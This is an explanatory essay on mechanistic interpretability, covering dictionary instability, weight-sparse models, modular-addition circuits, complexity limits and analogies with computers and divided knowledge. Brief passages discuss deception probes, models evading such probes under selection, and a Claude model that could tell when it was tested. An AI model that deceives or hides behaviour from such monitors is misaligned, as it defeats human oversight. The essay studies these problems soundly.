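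Dictionaries are more promising for generating hypotheses, since a probe can only find what someone has already thought to label. The DeepMind team used one to discover accidental differences in its own data, such as harmful and harmless prompts tending to end with different punctuation. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could uncover similar problems. In the exchange with Marks, one of the DeepMind researchers compared sparse autoencoders to clustering, which is useful for exploring data but doesn't reveal a single correct grouping. Marks largely agreed and thought that approximate understanding could still be valuable.

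### Which dictionary is the right one?

Two dictionaries for the same network can contain different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of sparse autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched each entry in one dictionary with its closest counterpart in the other, and counted the feature as shared if the two entries' encoder directions and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

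Two dictionaries of about 131,000 entries each for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their entries, so together they contain about 223,000 different entries. Smaller dictionaries for a smaller model, Pythia 160M, shared 42%. After nine runs on that model, about 35% of a typical dictionary's entries had still appeared in no other run. Many of the unshared entries had good explanations, so they were not simply noise.

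Larger dictionaries overlapped less. The older design, which penalizes total activation, was more stable than TopK. Earlier studies had found more than 90% overlap between small dictionaries of that kind on GPT-2. But TopK was much better at recovering known features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, which complicates the choice of method.

Changing the dictionary's size causes a related problem. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) describes experiments that move entries from a large dictionary into a smaller one. Some of these entries improve the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary must have missed something. But entries in a large dictionary are often combinations of entries from a smaller one. No size tested gave a list that was both complete and made of indivisible parts.

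Researchers could settle these disagreements if they had a precise definition of a feature, but there is no agreed mathematical definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three candidates and found problems with each:

- A feature could be any function of the input. But then a mixture of "cat" and "car" would count as much as "cat" alone.
- A feature could be a property that people understand. This would exclude something useful that a network had discovered and people had not, such as an unfamiliar chemical structure that helps to predict the shape of a protein.
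- A feature could be a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a unit. They preferred this definition but admitted that it is slightly circular.

The third definition is also hard to apply to an existing model, because it depends on what would happen in a larger one. Defining features as whatever minimises the autoencoder's loss is precise, but the resulting features change with the dictionary's size and the value of $\lambda$, and training may not find the minimum. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues still described the notion of a feature as fuzzy.

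Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide activation space, not as a complete list of what the model uses. Leask advises choosing a dictionary size that suits the task or looking for another method. The Dallas experiment still works under this view, since swapping Texas for California changed Claude's answer whatever the features are called. But researchers could not use a dictionary to show that a model has no feature for deception, because the next dictionary might contain one.

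### Training networks to have readable parts

All of these methods look for parts in a finished network. OpenAI researchers instead tried to train language models whose parts would be easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), training forces most of the weights to be exactly zero, so each unit connects to only a few others. This makes it harder to spread one feature over many units.

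The researchers trained sparse and ordinary models to a similar loss and looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of several simple tasks. On average, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller. Removing only a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a post from late 2025 by one of the researchers, compares this with a well-known circuit from 2022, which needed more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each to explain one simple behaviour. The new circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and units, and a person can often understand one fully in a day. The post acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because the 2022 researchers had to work with an existing model.

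The post also reports that units and connections chosen at random from a sparse model are generally much less interpretable than those in the selected circuits. However, the later paper *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of individual nonzero weights can be explained, far more than in ordinary models.

Forcing weights to zero makes a network easier to read but less capable, because it removes much of the freedom that an ordinary network uses to store information. The sparse models retain only some ability to model language, and they are inefficient because standard hardware generally takes as long to multiply by a scattered zero as by any other number. According to the post, the method cannot itself scale to the most capable models, and the nearer goal is an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, a model from 2018.

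One possible way around the extra compute is to train a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one. The OpenAI researchers connected the two with bridges, which are linear maps that convert one model's activations into the other's. They trained the pair so that a computation could switch between sparse and ordinary layers and still predict text well. Researchers could then use the more readable sparse model to study the ordinary one, perhaps for a narrow range of behaviour. However, the two models might still work differently between the bridges.

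### The ambitious and the pragmatic camps

As of late 2026, researchers in mechanistic interpretability disagree about whether to keep trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The ambitious camp still aims to fully understand how a network works, while the pragmatic camp prefers methods that help with a specific problem, even if they explain only part of the model. Both positions took their current form in late 2025.

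*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) announced that the Google DeepMind team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team would choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on tasks that stand in for them. It recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting a model, reading its written reasoning or training a probe, and designing something new only when those fail. Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) supported this with Anthropic's work on a Claude model that could tell when it was being tested. Adding a direction to the model's activations had worked better than more complex methods.

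The ambitious camp mainly argues that partial methods can fail without warning. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* compares them to changing software settings until a program seems to work, without knowing when it will break again. A detailed understanding of the mechanism would be more likely to apply to future systems and to reveal problems that don't show in a model's behaviour. The post adds that researchers can measure progress without a perfect definition of understanding, by replacing activations with those that an explanation predicts and seeing how much performance falls. Every current method scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind.

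A commenter on that post objected that complete understanding is impossible because a capable model contains too much detail about the world for one person to hold in mind. Unlimited time to investigate each question would not help, the commenter argued, because the person would still have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model. Approximate arguments are difficult too, because networks sometimes compensate when a researcher removes a part. The commenter also asked how the ambitious camp would differ from the pragmatic one if it settled for partial answers.

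The best reply is that if developers use a probe for deception to decide which models to keep, they may end up selecting models whose deception the probe can't detect. Another commenter argued that understanding the cause of deception would let developers correct it directly, and might be harder to evade than a probe. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* made a different criticism, that the most important scientific discoveries rarely came with a plan for how they would be useful.

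The camps overlap in practice. The commenter who considered full understanding unattainable still wanted most of the ambitious projects to continue, because they might produce new tools. The DeepMind team still sees a use for dictionaries in investigating puzzling behaviour, and weight-sparse research has continued in 2026.

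## Does understanding at one level carry over to the other?

Understanding at one level carries over only partly to the other, in either direction. A theory of a whole network can predict what share of its units will behave in a certain way, but not which ones. Researchers have recovered the algorithms of a few small networks by working up from their parts, but the same approach has failed on much smaller networks and on a computer chip whose design is fully known.

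### Why a theory of the function can't single out unit 317

The output of a network with one hidden layer is a sum over its units:

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x)$$

We can swap units 317 and 12 in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, and every output stays the same, because the next layer sums over the units and the order of a sum doesn't matter. A layer of 512 units has more than $10^{1166}$ such arrangements.

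The starting weights of every unit in a layer come from the same random distribution, and gradient descent applies the same rule to each unit, so every ordering of the trained units is equally likely. A theory that starts from the architecture, the data and the training method must therefore predict the same thing about unit 317 as about unit 12 in the same layer.

This might seem to be only a matter of labels, since we could still ask whether some unit, whatever its number, detects a given property. But the function often leaves that open too. For any $x$ between $-1$ and $1$,

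$$|x| = \max(0,x) + \max(0,-x), \qquad |x| = 1 + 2\max(0,x) - \max(0,x+1)$$

The first network has a unit that is active only for negative inputs. The second has no such unit, because one of its units is active for positive inputs and the other for all inputs above $-1$. So someone who knew the function perfectly could not tell from that alone whether any unit detects negative numbers.

### How mean-field theory follows a population of units

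Mean-field theory makes use of the fact that units are interchangeable. It ignores their labels and tracks a distribution $\rho$, the proportion of units that have each combination of weights. If we divide the sum above by the number of units, the output of a very wide network becomes an average over this distribution:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x) \;\longrightarrow\; \int a\,\sigma(w\cdot x)\,d\rho(a,w)$$

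Each unit affects the others only through $f$. With half the squared error as the loss and a suitably scaled learning rate, a unit with weights $\theta = (a, w)$ moves according to

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla_\theta\; \text{average over } x \text{ of } \big(f(x) - y\big)\,a\,\sigma(w\cdot x)$$

Units with the same weights move together during training, so the whole population flows like a fluid. The neural tangent kernel calculation divides the sum over the network's $m$ hidden units by $\sqrt m$, which lets the network learn while each weight barely moves. Mean-field theory divides by $m$ instead, so the weights have to move a noticeable distance, and the theory can therefore describe feature learning.

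A network of linear units illustrates this kind of prediction. Let $f(x) = \frac1m\sum_j a_jw_jx$, let the target be $x$, and draw every starting weight independently from a standard normal distribution. At first, $a_j$ and $w_j$ have the same sign in half of the units. Those units push the output in the right direction, and the others push it in the wrong one. During training, $a_j + w_j$ grows by the same factor $g$ in every unit, while $a_j - w_j$ shrinks by that factor. The average of $a_jw_j$ is then $(g^2 - g^{-2})/2$, which reaches the target value of 1 when $g^2 = 1 + \sqrt2$. At that point, the two weights have the same sign in exactly 75% of the units.

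With 10,000 units, the actual share would typically be within about half a percentage point of 75%. To find out whether unit 317 belongs to that 75%, we would need its starting weights. The 75% is the kind of coarse statistic that Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics to predict.

### Neuroscience methods on a known computer chip

The opposite task is to work out what a system does from measurements of its parts. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording tried this on the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers. Their simulation of its 3,510 transistors and all their connections was accurate enough to run the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They treated the transistors as neurons and the games as behaviours, then applied standard neuroscience methods.

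First they disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still produced its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Another 186 transistors each stopped only one game when disabled. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two bits, and are not specific to any game, though a neuroscientist might conclude from these results that the chip contains Donkey Kong transistors.

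Correlations also misled them. Some transistors switched at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel, but none of the five they examined was directly related to that brightness. They also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, one of which followed the chip's clock and another the signal for reading or writing memory. Both signals are real, but finding them does little to explain how the chip processes information.

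An excellent explanation of the chip already exists. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and sends numbers to circuits such as adders. These circuits are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Because this explanation exists, the experiment is evidence against the methods, two of which, correlation and ablation, are also standard for studying units in neural networks. The test was fairly harsh because the researchers simulated only the start of three games. Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from disabling transistors if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. They also note that someone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one.

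Nobody has an established explanation of a trained network against which to check interpretability methods. When a method fails, the method may be poor, or the network may have no simple explanation.

### How a network learned to add on a circle

Researchers did much better with modular addition, in which the count returns to 0 after reaching a fixed number, as on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer with 512 hidden units to add modulo 113, then worked out the algorithm it had learned.

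The network places each number on a circle. For a frequency $k$, let $w = 2\pi k/113$. The inputs $a$ and $b$ become $\cos wa$, $\sin wa$, $\cos wb$ and $\sin wb$. The network then combines them as in the trigonometric identities

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa\,\cos wb + \cos wa\,\sin wb$$

Finally, it gives each possible answer $c$ the score

$$\cos w(a+b-c) = \cos w(a+b)\,\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\,\sin wc$$

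The score is 1 for the correct answer. For example, if $a = 100$ and $b = 50$, the correct answer is $c = 37$, so $a + b - c = 113$, which is a whole number of turns around the circle.

With one frequency, the correct answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores 0.998. The network widens this gap by adding the scores for five frequencies, $k = 14$, $35$, $41$, $42$ and $52$. If all five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer 2.59, because no wrong answer is close to the right one on all five circles.

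The units fit this account well. For 433 of the 512, a formula in sines and cosines of a single frequency explains over 85% of the variation in activation. Replacing those units' activations with the formulas' values did not change the accuracy. Keeping only ten directions in the activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, halved the loss. Removing those ten directions instead made the network perform worse than uniform guessing.

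Understanding the parts also helped explain why the network as a whole showed grokking, generalising only after about 10,000 passes through the data. The researchers measured how much the network's answers depended on the five frequencies and found that the circuit formed gradually between passes 1,400 and 9,400. Test performance then improved suddenly as weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers. They still could not predict when the improvement would come.

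### A dispute about the middle of the calculation

Later researchers disagreed about how networks combine the two inputs. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that some networks do it by averaging the two points on the circle. The average lies inside the circle, at a distance of $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$ from the centre, so the score becomes

$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c)$$

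They named this algorithm the Pizza and the original one the Clock. The Pizza is easier for rectified linear units because it requires an absolute value, whereas the Clock requires multiplication. But two inputs on opposite sides of the circle average to the centre, where the answer is lost. Using several frequencies helps. For example, in a network that adds modulo 59, two inputs that are 29 apart have a factor of 0.03 when $k = 1$, but 0.999 when $k = 2$.

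In a network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores for a single circle, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. A network with ordinary attention seemed to use the Clock.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argued that Clock and Pizza networks use the same algorithm. They grouped units by frequency and studied the sums entering the nonlinearity for each group as a whole. In a Clock network published by Zhong and colleagues, two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variation within a group, and the sums formed the same disc as in a Pizza network. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the original Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

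*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* describes what the circuits for this task have in common. Each frequency places the numbers on a circle and narrows the answer to a set of neighbours on that circle. The network then combines these sets. Roughly $\log n$ frequencies are enough to add modulo $n$.

In all of these accounts, the network places the inputs on circles and gives the highest score to the correct sum. The accounts differ on what the network calculates between those two steps, even though every researcher could inspect every weight.

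### What one unit contributes, and why it learns its frequency

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, gave a more complete account of a simpler network, with 512 units in one hidden layer and no attention. It adds modulo 23. After training, a unit's input and output weights both follow a cosine wave of the same frequency. The output wave's phase is twice the input wave's phase $\phi$. If we replace the rectified linear function with squaring, which leaves the trained network's accuracy at 100%, a unit's contribution to the score for answer $c$ is proportional to

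$$\cos^2\!\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big[\cos w(a+b-c) + 2\cos(wc + 2\phi) + \cos\big(w(a+b+c) + 4\phi\big)\Big]$$

The first term in the brackets favours the correct answer. The other two are noise that depends on $\phi$, so a single unit often favours a wrong answer. But when four units have the same frequency and phases of 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°, their noise cancels exactly and their first terms add up.

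Combining the outputs of all the units still leaves some errors. When the network adds 3 and 5, the score is highest at the correct answer, 8, but it also has two false peaks, half as high, at 6 and 10, which are twice each input.

A frequency, a phase and a size describe each unit almost completely, but how a unit helps the network add also depends on the other units. Their phases must be spread out for the noise to cancel. We can understand how the whole network adds from the general properties of its population of units. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that if units have random, independent phases and matching output weights, the probability of a correct answer tends to 1 as the number of units grows.

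He, Wang and colleagues also explained why each unit ends up with one frequency. Its random starting weights mix all the frequencies, and these grow at different rates. The frequency that comes to dominate tends to be one that starts large and whose input and output phases are already nearly aligned. They proved this for the squaring function and small starting weights. Someone who had recorded unit 317's starting weights could therefore predict its final frequency well. Without that record, the theory still predicts that all 11 possible frequencies will appear in a wide network, with their phases spread evenly.

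Gromov's *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) gives a formula for weights that solve modular arithmetic tasks. *Assign and Add* (2026) found a unit that matches this formula almost perfectly in a network trained on a broader arithmetic task. Gromov's paper also reports that infinitely wide networks in the lazy regime do not grok modular arithmetic tasks, so the circuit seems to depend on feature learning.

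### Networks with 10, 32 and 432 weights

The transformer that adds modulo 113 has more than 200,000 weights. The networks in AlgZoo, the Alignment Research Center's collection, have between 8 and 1,408 weights, but most of them are less well understood than the transformer.

ARC's network with 10 weights identifies the second largest of two numbers, which is the smaller one. Its rectified linear units divide the plane of possible inputs into regions, and within each region the difference between its two output scores is $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are positive. In four regions, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to prove the answer right. In the other two, the coefficients agree to about 1 part in 2,000, which leaves a thin wedge of inputs where the network makes mistakes.

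ARC judges such an explanation by adding up, in bits, how surprising its facts are. The signs and sizes of the weights contribute 14 bits, the four comparisons contribute 4, and the two near-equalities contribute 22, for a total of 40. ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total is no more than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights. It considers 40 bits a plausible match for that amount in this network.

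Checking regions one by one soon becomes impractical, because their number can grow exponentially with depth. ARC used approximate symmetries to shorten the work for the 32-weight network that finds the second largest of three numbers. ARC more or less understands that network, and used its analysis to build a version by hand that raised the accuracy from 98.5% to 99.99%.

Neither method was enough for the network with 432 weights, which finds the second largest of ten numbers, so ARC looked for the roles of individual units. Two of its 16 units approximately follow the rule

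$$u_{\text{new}} = \max(0,\, u + v), \qquad v_{\text{new}} = \max(0,\, x - u - v)$$

where $x$ is the latest number. If $u + v$ was the largest number so far, $u$ now stores that old maximum, and $v$ stores the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. Their sum is the new maximum, so the rule keeps working. On the sequence 3, 5, 4, the pair $(u, v)$ goes from $(0, 3)$ to $(3, 2)$ to $(5, 0)$.

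Three more units store related quantities, including maxima that leave out one of the earlier numbers. The approximations get worse as ARC adds more complicated units to its explanation, which covers only these five. People who took up ARC's challenge have since described more units, but largely by observing activations rather than working from the weights.

A network's size is therefore a poor guide to how easily we can explain it. Modular addition has a symmetry that makes sine waves a natural description, and mathematicians already knew the relevant trigonometric identities. Finding the second largest number has no equally convenient mathematics. The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because ARC's standard is stricter. ARC wants to estimate the network's accuracy from its weights, while Nanda and colleagues checked their account by running the network.

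### Questions that are easy for linear classifiers and hard for networks

Some explanations are hard to find even in principle. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how much computation it takes to answer the same questions about different kinds of model with binary inputs.

For a linear classifier, we can find the fewest inputs that must change to reverse a decision. We rank the inputs by how much changing each one could lower the score, then change them in that order until the score falls below zero. If the score is 5 and the largest possible reductions are 3, 2.5 and 1, two changes are enough.

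The same shortcut fails for a network because the effect of one input depends on the others. A network can encode a logic puzzle. The unit $\max(0,\, x_3 - x_1 - x_2)$ outputs 1 only when the condition "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or not $x_3$" fails. With one such unit for each condition, a network can output yes only when every condition holds. Finding out whether any change to the input would turn a no into a yes then requires solving the puzzle. Puzzles of this kind are NP-complete, so a fast method for all of them would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that seem to need exponential time.

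| Question about one decision | Linear classifier | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|
| How few inputs must change to reverse it? | Easy | NP-complete |
| Do the values of these inputs guarantee it? | Easy | As hard as proving that a puzzle has no solution |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees it? | Easy | Probably harder still |
| If we fix some inputs, how many settings of the rest give a yes? | Hard | Hard |

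Even a linear classifier has one hard entry, because counting the settings exactly can require adding up an enormous number of combinations.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) asked similar questions about units instead of inputs in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, such as which is the smallest set of units that preserves a behaviour. A layer of 512 units has about $10^{154}$ subsets. They proved that many of these searches are intractable in the worst case, some even when an approximate answer is enough.

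They also identified easier versions. Suppose we remove units in a fixed order until none are left. The behaviour is present at the start and absent at the end, so at some step removing one unit destroys it. We can find such a step among 512 units with about nine tests by repeatedly halving the range. The units that remain just before that step form a working circuit with at least one essential member, but the circuit may also contain hundreds of units that do nothing useful.

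### Might there be no short explanation to find?

Lillicrap and Kording argue that capable networks may store too many arbitrary facts to have a short description. If so, even unlimited computing power would not let us find one. A network that has memorised random labels, for example, clearly has no short description.

Jonas and Kording argue that if the brain is simple, scientists can guess a model, test it and improve it until they have the right one, but that this process may never converge if the brain isn't simple.

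Some networks have short descriptions. In one trained on modular addition, five frequencies and a few identities replace most of 200,000 weights. But a description can be short and still explain nothing. The 432 weights of ARC's network take up less than 2 kilobytes at 32 bits each, so a lack of short descriptions can't be what makes it hard to understand. A training program and its random seed could also exactly specify a network trained on artificial data, and the program might be only a page long. Running it would reproduce the weights without explaining them.

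### Do worst-case results apply to trained networks?

If NP-complete problems have no fast solution, as most theorists assume, a hardness theorem rules out any efficient method that works for every network. A method could still work well on the networks people actually train. Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true, is an encouraging precedent. It is NP-complete, but engineers routinely solve practical cases with huge numbers of variables because those cases have structure that the worst ones lack.

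Trained networks have structure too. Gradient descent has great difficulty finding some functions, such as parity over many bits, so it may rarely produce anything like a network built to encode a hard puzzle. Nanda and colleagues used the sine waves in the weights to decide where to look, instead of searching through subsets of units. In language models, Arora and colleagues found circuits of about 200 units by using gradients to estimate each unit's effect. Nobody has shown that those circuits are the smallest possible, but they are small enough to be useful.

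This is a good reply to anyone who treats the theorems as proof that interpretability must fail. It is weaker if someone wants to hide a behaviour, because that person could build the hard case on purpose. It also doesn't guarantee that ordinary training will produce a network people can understand, and ARC's network came from ordinary training. The theorems can't settle whether people can understand that network. They describe how the work grows as networks get larger, so they don't rule out an explanation of one network with 432 weights.

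## Is not understanding a network like not understanding a computer?

No one person understands all of a modern processor, an airliner, or the Linux kernel, the central program of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. People still rely on all three because thousands of engineers each understand a piece and know how it connects to the others. An opaque neural network might just be another machine too big for one person to understand.

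The comparison works well for the software that trains a network. It fails for the learned weights, because most of what one person doesn't understand about them is unknown to everyone else too.

### An argument on LessWrong

In *Open thread, Nov. 16* (2015), a user of the discussion site LessWrong complained that recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, felt like voodoo. The user said people were training them to write convincing C code, with the indentation right and the variables slightly wrong, but didn't seem to understand what their programs were doing. Someone replied that the results were indeed hard to interpret, but asked why that mattered and whether the user really understood their own computer's hardware or operating system.

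Another commenter said networks are different because even the person who created and trained a recurrent network might not understand it. Someone replied that no one person understands the Linux kernel or a modern processor any more either, because they are too big. The next commenter objected that, unlike the kernel, a network can be created by one person who then fails to understand it. The kernel grew too big for any one author to understand because many people wrote it, and each of them understood the part they wrote.

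A further comment corrected the word "create", pointing out that people make networks with a powerful general optimiser and without one can build only small, simple networks by hand. The correction matters because people made the detailed choices in the kernel, whereas gradient descent made those in the network, so there is no designer to ask why they were made.

Someone in the same discussion claimed that kernels and processors are "piecewise-understandable" and networks are not. A commenter replied that a single unit is often something like a logistic regression, which they understood pretty well, and that they also understood 16-bit adders pretty well. With the remark about adders, the commenter could have been defending the analogy, since networks and processors both have simple pieces, or joking about how little knowing about adders helps anyone understand a processor. Either way, the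 reply raises the question of whether a unit is a piece of a network in the way an adder is a piece of a processor.

### Why an adder is easier to build on than a unit

An adder works through two 16-bit numbers one binary digit at a time. At position $i$ it takes the digits $a_i$ and $b_i$ and a carry $c_i$ from the position before, and produces a digit $s_i$ and a new carry $c_{i+1}$ that satisfy

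$$a_i + b_i + c_i = s_i + 2c_{i+1}$$

Multiply the equation for each position by $2^i$ and add up all 16. Every carry between two neighbouring positions appears once on each side and cancels, which leaves

$$A + B + c_0 = S + 2^{16}c_{16}$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the two input numbers and $S$ is the 16-digit output. With no initial carry, this proves the adder right for all $2^{32}$ pairs of inputs, about 4.3 billion, without testing any of them. A processor designer can now use the second equation and forget the digits.

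Logistic regression is a linear classifier that outputs a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w\cdot x + b)}}$$

When a doctor uses one to estimate the risk of a disease, the input variables have names, such as age and blood pressure, and the output has a stated meaning. A hidden unit can have the same formula, but its inputs are the activations of other units, and nobody has said what those stand for or what the unit's own output should be. An adder that returns 5 for 2 + 2 is broken, but we have no such standard for a hidden unit, so we have no equivalent of the second equation to use in reasoning about the next layer.

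In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962) described systems that people can understand in pieces. He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions among its subsystems are weak but not negligible. Suppose a machine has 100 parts in ten groups of ten, so that 4,950 pairs of parts could interact. If the groups affect one another only as wholes, an engineer can study the 450 pairs inside groups and the 45 pairs of groups, a tenth as many.

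The saving is much larger in his example of a safe. A safe with ten dials and 100 settings on each has $100^{10}$ combinations, so a burglar would need about $5 \times 10^{19}$ attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, the burglar can solve the dials separately in about 500 attempts. Similarly, an engineer with a specification can check one component against it without running every combination of the others.

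Herbert Simon also explained why so many complex things have this structure. In his parable, two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, build watches of 1,000 parts, and the telephone keeps interrupting them. Tempus's unfinished watch falls apart at every interruption. Hora builds each watch from 111 subassemblies of ten pieces each and loses only the current one. With a 1% chance of interruption at each step, Hora completes about nine subassemblies in ten attempts, while Tempus completes a watch about once in 23,000 attempts.

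This reason for expecting separable parts doesn't obviously apply to a trained network, because gradient descent changes all the weights slightly at each step and doesn't need to finish one component before starting another. Some separation appears anyway. The units of the network that adds modulo 113 fall into groups by frequency, and the place-recognition network relies on a small group of units to recognise ski resorts. But researchers had to discover those groups, and different groups may share units.

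Simon warned that we might be largely unable to understand complex systems that lack such a hierarchy, because analysing their interactions in enough detail would take more memory or calculation than people can manage. Dense networks are a plausible example, though they do have some structure, as the groups above show.

### Knowing things through other people

Philosophers have a theory of how people can rely on what others know. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) starts from the fact that most of us have no direct evidence for most of what we believe. Most people who believe that smoking causes cancer, for example, have never examined the studies. Hardwig argues that their belief is still rational if they have good reasons to think that somebody else has good reasons for it. Someone who insisted on checking everything personally would have cruder and less reliable beliefs.

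Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's main example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. The physicists then looked through 2.5 million pictures to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper, and none of them could have done the experiment alone.

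An airliner depends on similar chains. A metallurgist tests an alloy, a structural engineer relies on the test to show that a wing will hold, and a third engineer combines that result with a colleague's work on the engines to conclude that the aircraft is safe. A pilot then relies on the third engineer. Nobody in the chain has all the evidence. Hardwig thinks we must either accept that people can know things vicariously, perhaps without fully understanding them, or say that the community knows things that no individual in it knows.

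The analogy with networks needs something like the second answer, applied to understanding. But under either answer, Hardwig requires a sound chain of appeals to end with somebody who has the evidence. If a passenger asks why the wing has a particular thickness, the airline can pass the question along until it reaches an engineer who knows. Even the best researchers at the company that trained a language model usually can't tell a user why it produced a particular word.

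People do rely on such a chain for some questions about a network. A hospital may rely on a developer's claim that an image classifier is right 95% of the time, and the developer may rely on a tester who measured it. The tester has good evidence about the classifier's accuracy but no evidence about how it works. This is ordinary epistemic dependence, as is much of the trust people place in networks.

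Hiller and Randall (2022) argue in *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge* that a group can know something none of its members knows, as long as its arrangements for handling knowledge work properly. Interpretability researchers could in principle understand a language model this way, with one team explaining its grammar and another its recall of facts. At present, their explanations cover only a small share of any large model. The field might therefore achieve collective understanding later, but the analogy with a computer presupposes that we already have it.

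### Making a pencil and making a network

The well-known essay *I, Pencil* (Read, 1958) describes an even more extreme case of divided knowledge. It claims that no one knows how to make an ordinary pencil. The cedar came from California, the graphite from Ceylon and an ingredient of the eraser from the Dutch East Indies. The factory baked the leads, but other people made the ovens, fuel and lacquer. Each person contributed a little of the know-how, and most of them weren't thinking about pencils.

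Read used the pencil to argue for free markets, because no central planner had directed this work. The pencil is therefore a better match for a network than an airliner is, since nobody plans a network's details either. But somebody knew how to do each step of making the pencil. Read's claim is also about how to make a pencil, whereas anyone who picks one up can see how it works.

A trained network is close to the opposite. One person with a computer and some free software can make a small one in an afternoon and may still be unable to say how it works. That person relies on the people who built the computer and wrote the software, but all of them together couldn't explain the network either.

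### Does the training software fit the comparison?

We can test the analogy by asking whether somebody understands each part, whether the parts have specified interfaces, and whether anyone recorded the reasons for the design. The answers differ between the training program and the program it produces. One of the LessWrong commenters also drew this distinction.

The training software does well on all three. Gyges points out in *Do we understand how neural networks work?* that people must understand the mathematics of the layers, the training method and the objective, because somebody had to write them as code. Few people know all the software that a training run depends on, but each part of it has authors and manuals.

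The interfaces let those authors work separately. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, illustrates this with a program that computes factorials, such as $4! = 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1 = 24$. An iterative version keeps a running product, while a recursive version first finds $3!$, by way of $2!$ and $1!$, and then multiplies it by 4. Somebody building a climate model can use either version without knowing which it is. Similarly, a programmer can call a function that applies a unit's nonlinearity without reading its code.

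The record of reasons has some gaps. The LessWrong commenter found most learning programs straightforward but described the choice of settings, such as the number of layers, as black magic. Theory has since explained some of these choices, including how the learning rate should change with width. For others, the recorded reason is still that they worked better in an experiment. Conventional engineers also keep designs because they passed a test, so this weakens the comparison only slightly.

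### Do the learned weights fit?

Researchers know the formula for each part of a network, but usually not the part's role. The activation of any unit in GPT-2 XL can be calculated, yet GPT-4 wrote good explanations for very few of the units. Researchers have done better with selected circuits, so they understand some of the parts.

The interface between two layers of a network specifies the format of the numbers passed between them, but not their meaning. If a layer has 512 units, the next layer must take 512 numbers as input, and the code enforces this. But if we moved a layer into another network that had learned the same task from different random weights, the result would usually fail, because the same numbers would mean different things in the two networks. In a computer, by contrast, a programmer can replace an adder or a factorial function with any other that meets the specification.

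Researchers can sometimes infer what passes between layers. In their experiment with Texas and California, Lindsey and colleagues found that one part of the model supplied a state and another used it to find the capital. The connection between the two parts acted like an interface, but nobody had specified it, and it might not last through further training.

The largest difference is that a network has no record of the reasons for its weights. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) makes this point by saying that people grow networks instead of building them. A defender of the analogy could reply that a network's history is better documented than a kernel's, because a developer can save every training example and gradient and so account exactly for any weight's value. If a weight is 0.37, the log would contain its starting value and each small change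 that led to it.

Such a log shows how the weight came to be 0.37 but not what the weight is for. An engineer might note in a kernel's history that a line of code stops two programs from writing to the same memory at once, and another engineer could use that note to decide whether the line is still necessary. A record of a million gradient updates would be little help in deciding whether a weight is still necessary. Researchers can sometimes use theory to work out from the training history what a weight is for, as they did for the small network whose units each settle on one frequency, but only in networks much simpler than a language model.

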